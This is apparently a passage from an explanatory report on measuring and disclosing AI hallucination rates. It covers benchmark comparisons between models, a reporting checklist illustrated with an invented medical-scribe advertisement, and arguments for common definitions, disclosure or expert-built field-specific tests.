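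The headline went much further than that. PersonQA covers one kind of fact, and the comparison involved three models from one company. o4-mini is also smaller than o3, so it probably stores less information about public figures. Three months later, o3-mini, a slightly older reasoning model, had one of the lowest hallucination rates on Vectara's leaderboard, at 0.8% with high reasoning effort.

Later OpenAI models also did better than o3 and o4-mini. In typical ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5 Thinking's share of false claims was about a third of o3's. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 Thinking Mini gave about a third as many wrong answers as o4-mini. Each comparison used the same test for both models, so they are good evidence that the rise on PersonQA was not the start of a lasting trend at OpenAI.

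New models don't always hallucinate less. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, gave slightly more wrong answers on AA-Omniscience than Fable 5 did. Anyone who claims a trend should name the models and the test, and use the same version of the test throughout.

### A checklist for reporting a rate

Anyone who publishes a hallucination rate should cover eight points. The table applies them to an invented advertisement for an AI scribe: "Our notes have a hallucination rate of just 0.5%."

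| Point | What to report | For the scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | What the testers treated as true | A recording of the consultation |
| Errors counted | Which faults count and how the testers graded severity | Any unsupported statement, and separately those that could change the patient's care |
| Unit | Whether the rate is per claim, answer or conversation | 0.5% of sentences (60 of 12,000), but 12% of notes (48 of 400) |
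| Omissions | Whether the testers looked for them and what they found | Major omissions in 32 notes |
| Denominator | How many outputs the rate covers, and what happened to refusals and failures | 410 consultations, of which 10 produced no note |
| Judge and its error | Who decided, and how often they are wrong | Two outside doctors, who caught 45 of 50 errors planted to test them |
| Test version and settings | Date, product version, test material and settings | Version 3 in October 2026, with default settings, on routine family medicine appointments |
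| Uncertainty | A range for the rate, based on the size of the sample | Major hallucinations in 12 notes, or 3%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 5% |

The company could then write: "In October 2026, two outside doctors checked 400 notes from version 3 of our scribe against recordings of routine family medicine appointments. They found at least one unsupported statement in 12% of notes. In 3% of notes (95% interval: 2% to 5%), an unsupported statement could have changed the patient's care. An important detail was missing from 8% of notes. The doctors caught 45 of 50 errors planted to test them. The scribe failed to produce a note for 10 other appointments."

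This is less attractive than "just 0.5%", but a clinic could use it. A clinic with 200 similar appointments a week should expect about six notes with a dangerous invention and about 16 with an important omission, before anyone corrects them. It could not have worked out either number from the original advertisement.

A news report rarely has room for all eight points. The most important are usually the name of the test, the denominator and whether the model could look things up. A journalist can put the rest in a link or a note if the company has published them.

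### One definition, disclosure or tests for each field

A regulator could require every company to use the same definition. The main argument is that buyers could compare products, and vendors couldn't choose whichever definition makes them look best. Legal publishers, for example, could no longer call a tool "hallucination-free" on the grounds that its citations link to real cases. A standard would also protect honest companies. Pieces complained that no common severity system existed, and a company can't be sure that its stated rate of "severe" hallucinations is lawful if nobody has agreed on what "severe" means.

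Liu and colleagues make a related argument for a shared framework, but theirs lets each tester choose the reference and the rule for handling conflicts. A legal definition would have to set both for everyone, and a rule strict enough for a medical scribe would penalize a chatbot for adding useful background.

A common definition also wouldn't be enough to make rates comparable. When Vectara changed its articles and prompt but kept its definition, the rates of leading models more than doubled. The regulator would also have to specify the test material, judge and settings, and update them as models improved. Developers would have a strong incentive to train their models for that one test.

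The Texas settlement and the EU's Article 15 rely on disclosure instead. Disclosure works for any product and takes little effort, since a company that has calculated a rate already knows how it did it. Norman and colleagues compare disclosure to the list of side effects on a medicine label, and argue that companies should describe their models' expected behavior and error rates so users can make informed decisions.

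A company can accurately disclose how it measured its hallucination rate and still have used a bad test. If it disclosed that its own staff graded 200 easy summaries with a lenient definition, many buyers wouldn't recognize the problem. A hospital also can't determine from disclosures which of two products is safer if their makers used different methods. But disclosure does let experts and competitors find a test's weaknesses, which they can't do from a percentage alone.

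Norman and colleagues mainly propose a set of field-specific tests that experts would help design from the start. They want the questions, code and scores to be public and the tests to be repeatable, so that developers can use them during training. They illustrate the need for repeatable tests with an image-recognition contest in which one team submitted 200 models to the official scoring system, more than all other entrants combined.

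They argue for involving experts because of an experiment that went wrong. They collected 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnoses, and compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with those of a political consultant and a physician. An automated system scored all the answers on 12 measures and combined the results into an overall hallucination score, which was considerably worse for the physician than for the model.

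The physician hadn't cited any sources, and the scoring system counted this as a lack of evidence. When the researchers asked what he would cite if he had to, he replied "med school". His answers also contained more factual claims, which raised the score whether or not the claims were true. The experiment involved one physician and an old model, so it is weak evidence of how doctors compare with AI. But it is a clear example of a test that measured style instead of accuracy. A doctor would probably have noticed the problem before the researchers collected any data.

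Norman and colleagues' own definition has a similar weakness. It counts a statement as a hallucination if an expert judges it unverified, which includes statements without a source. A physician's correct but unsourced answer would therefore be a hallucination, whereas Magesh and colleagues would call it incomplete.

One objection is that experts often charge several hundred dollars an hour. Norman and colleagues reply that this is tiny compared with the cost of training a model, and that many developers can share the same questions for years. They also doubt the suggestion that the market will provide such tests, because a company has little reason to pay for one that its competitors can also use.

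Developers can train their models on public test questions, so Artificial Analysis and Vectara keep some or all of their test material private. A tester could publish the method, the scores and a sample of the questions, and let an independent body keep the remaining questions.

Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* proposes another alternative to a single rate. The charity plans to assess chatbots on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, and to publish the results in full. Separate scores would show, for example, that a chatbot is usually accurate but slow to reflect a change in the law. Readers would have to decide how much each score matters, and civic responsibility will be harder to judge consistently than whether a date or dose is correct.

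Disclosure is probably the best general requirement, because it applies to products whose risks nobody has studied yet and doesn't force one definition on all of them. Where a task is narrow and errors are dangerous, regulators should also require a common test. Clinical notes are a good candidate, since the recording of the visit provides a clear reference and doctors can agree in advance on which errors would change a patient's care. Vendors could still publish their own rates, but hospitals would also have a rate measured the same way for every product.
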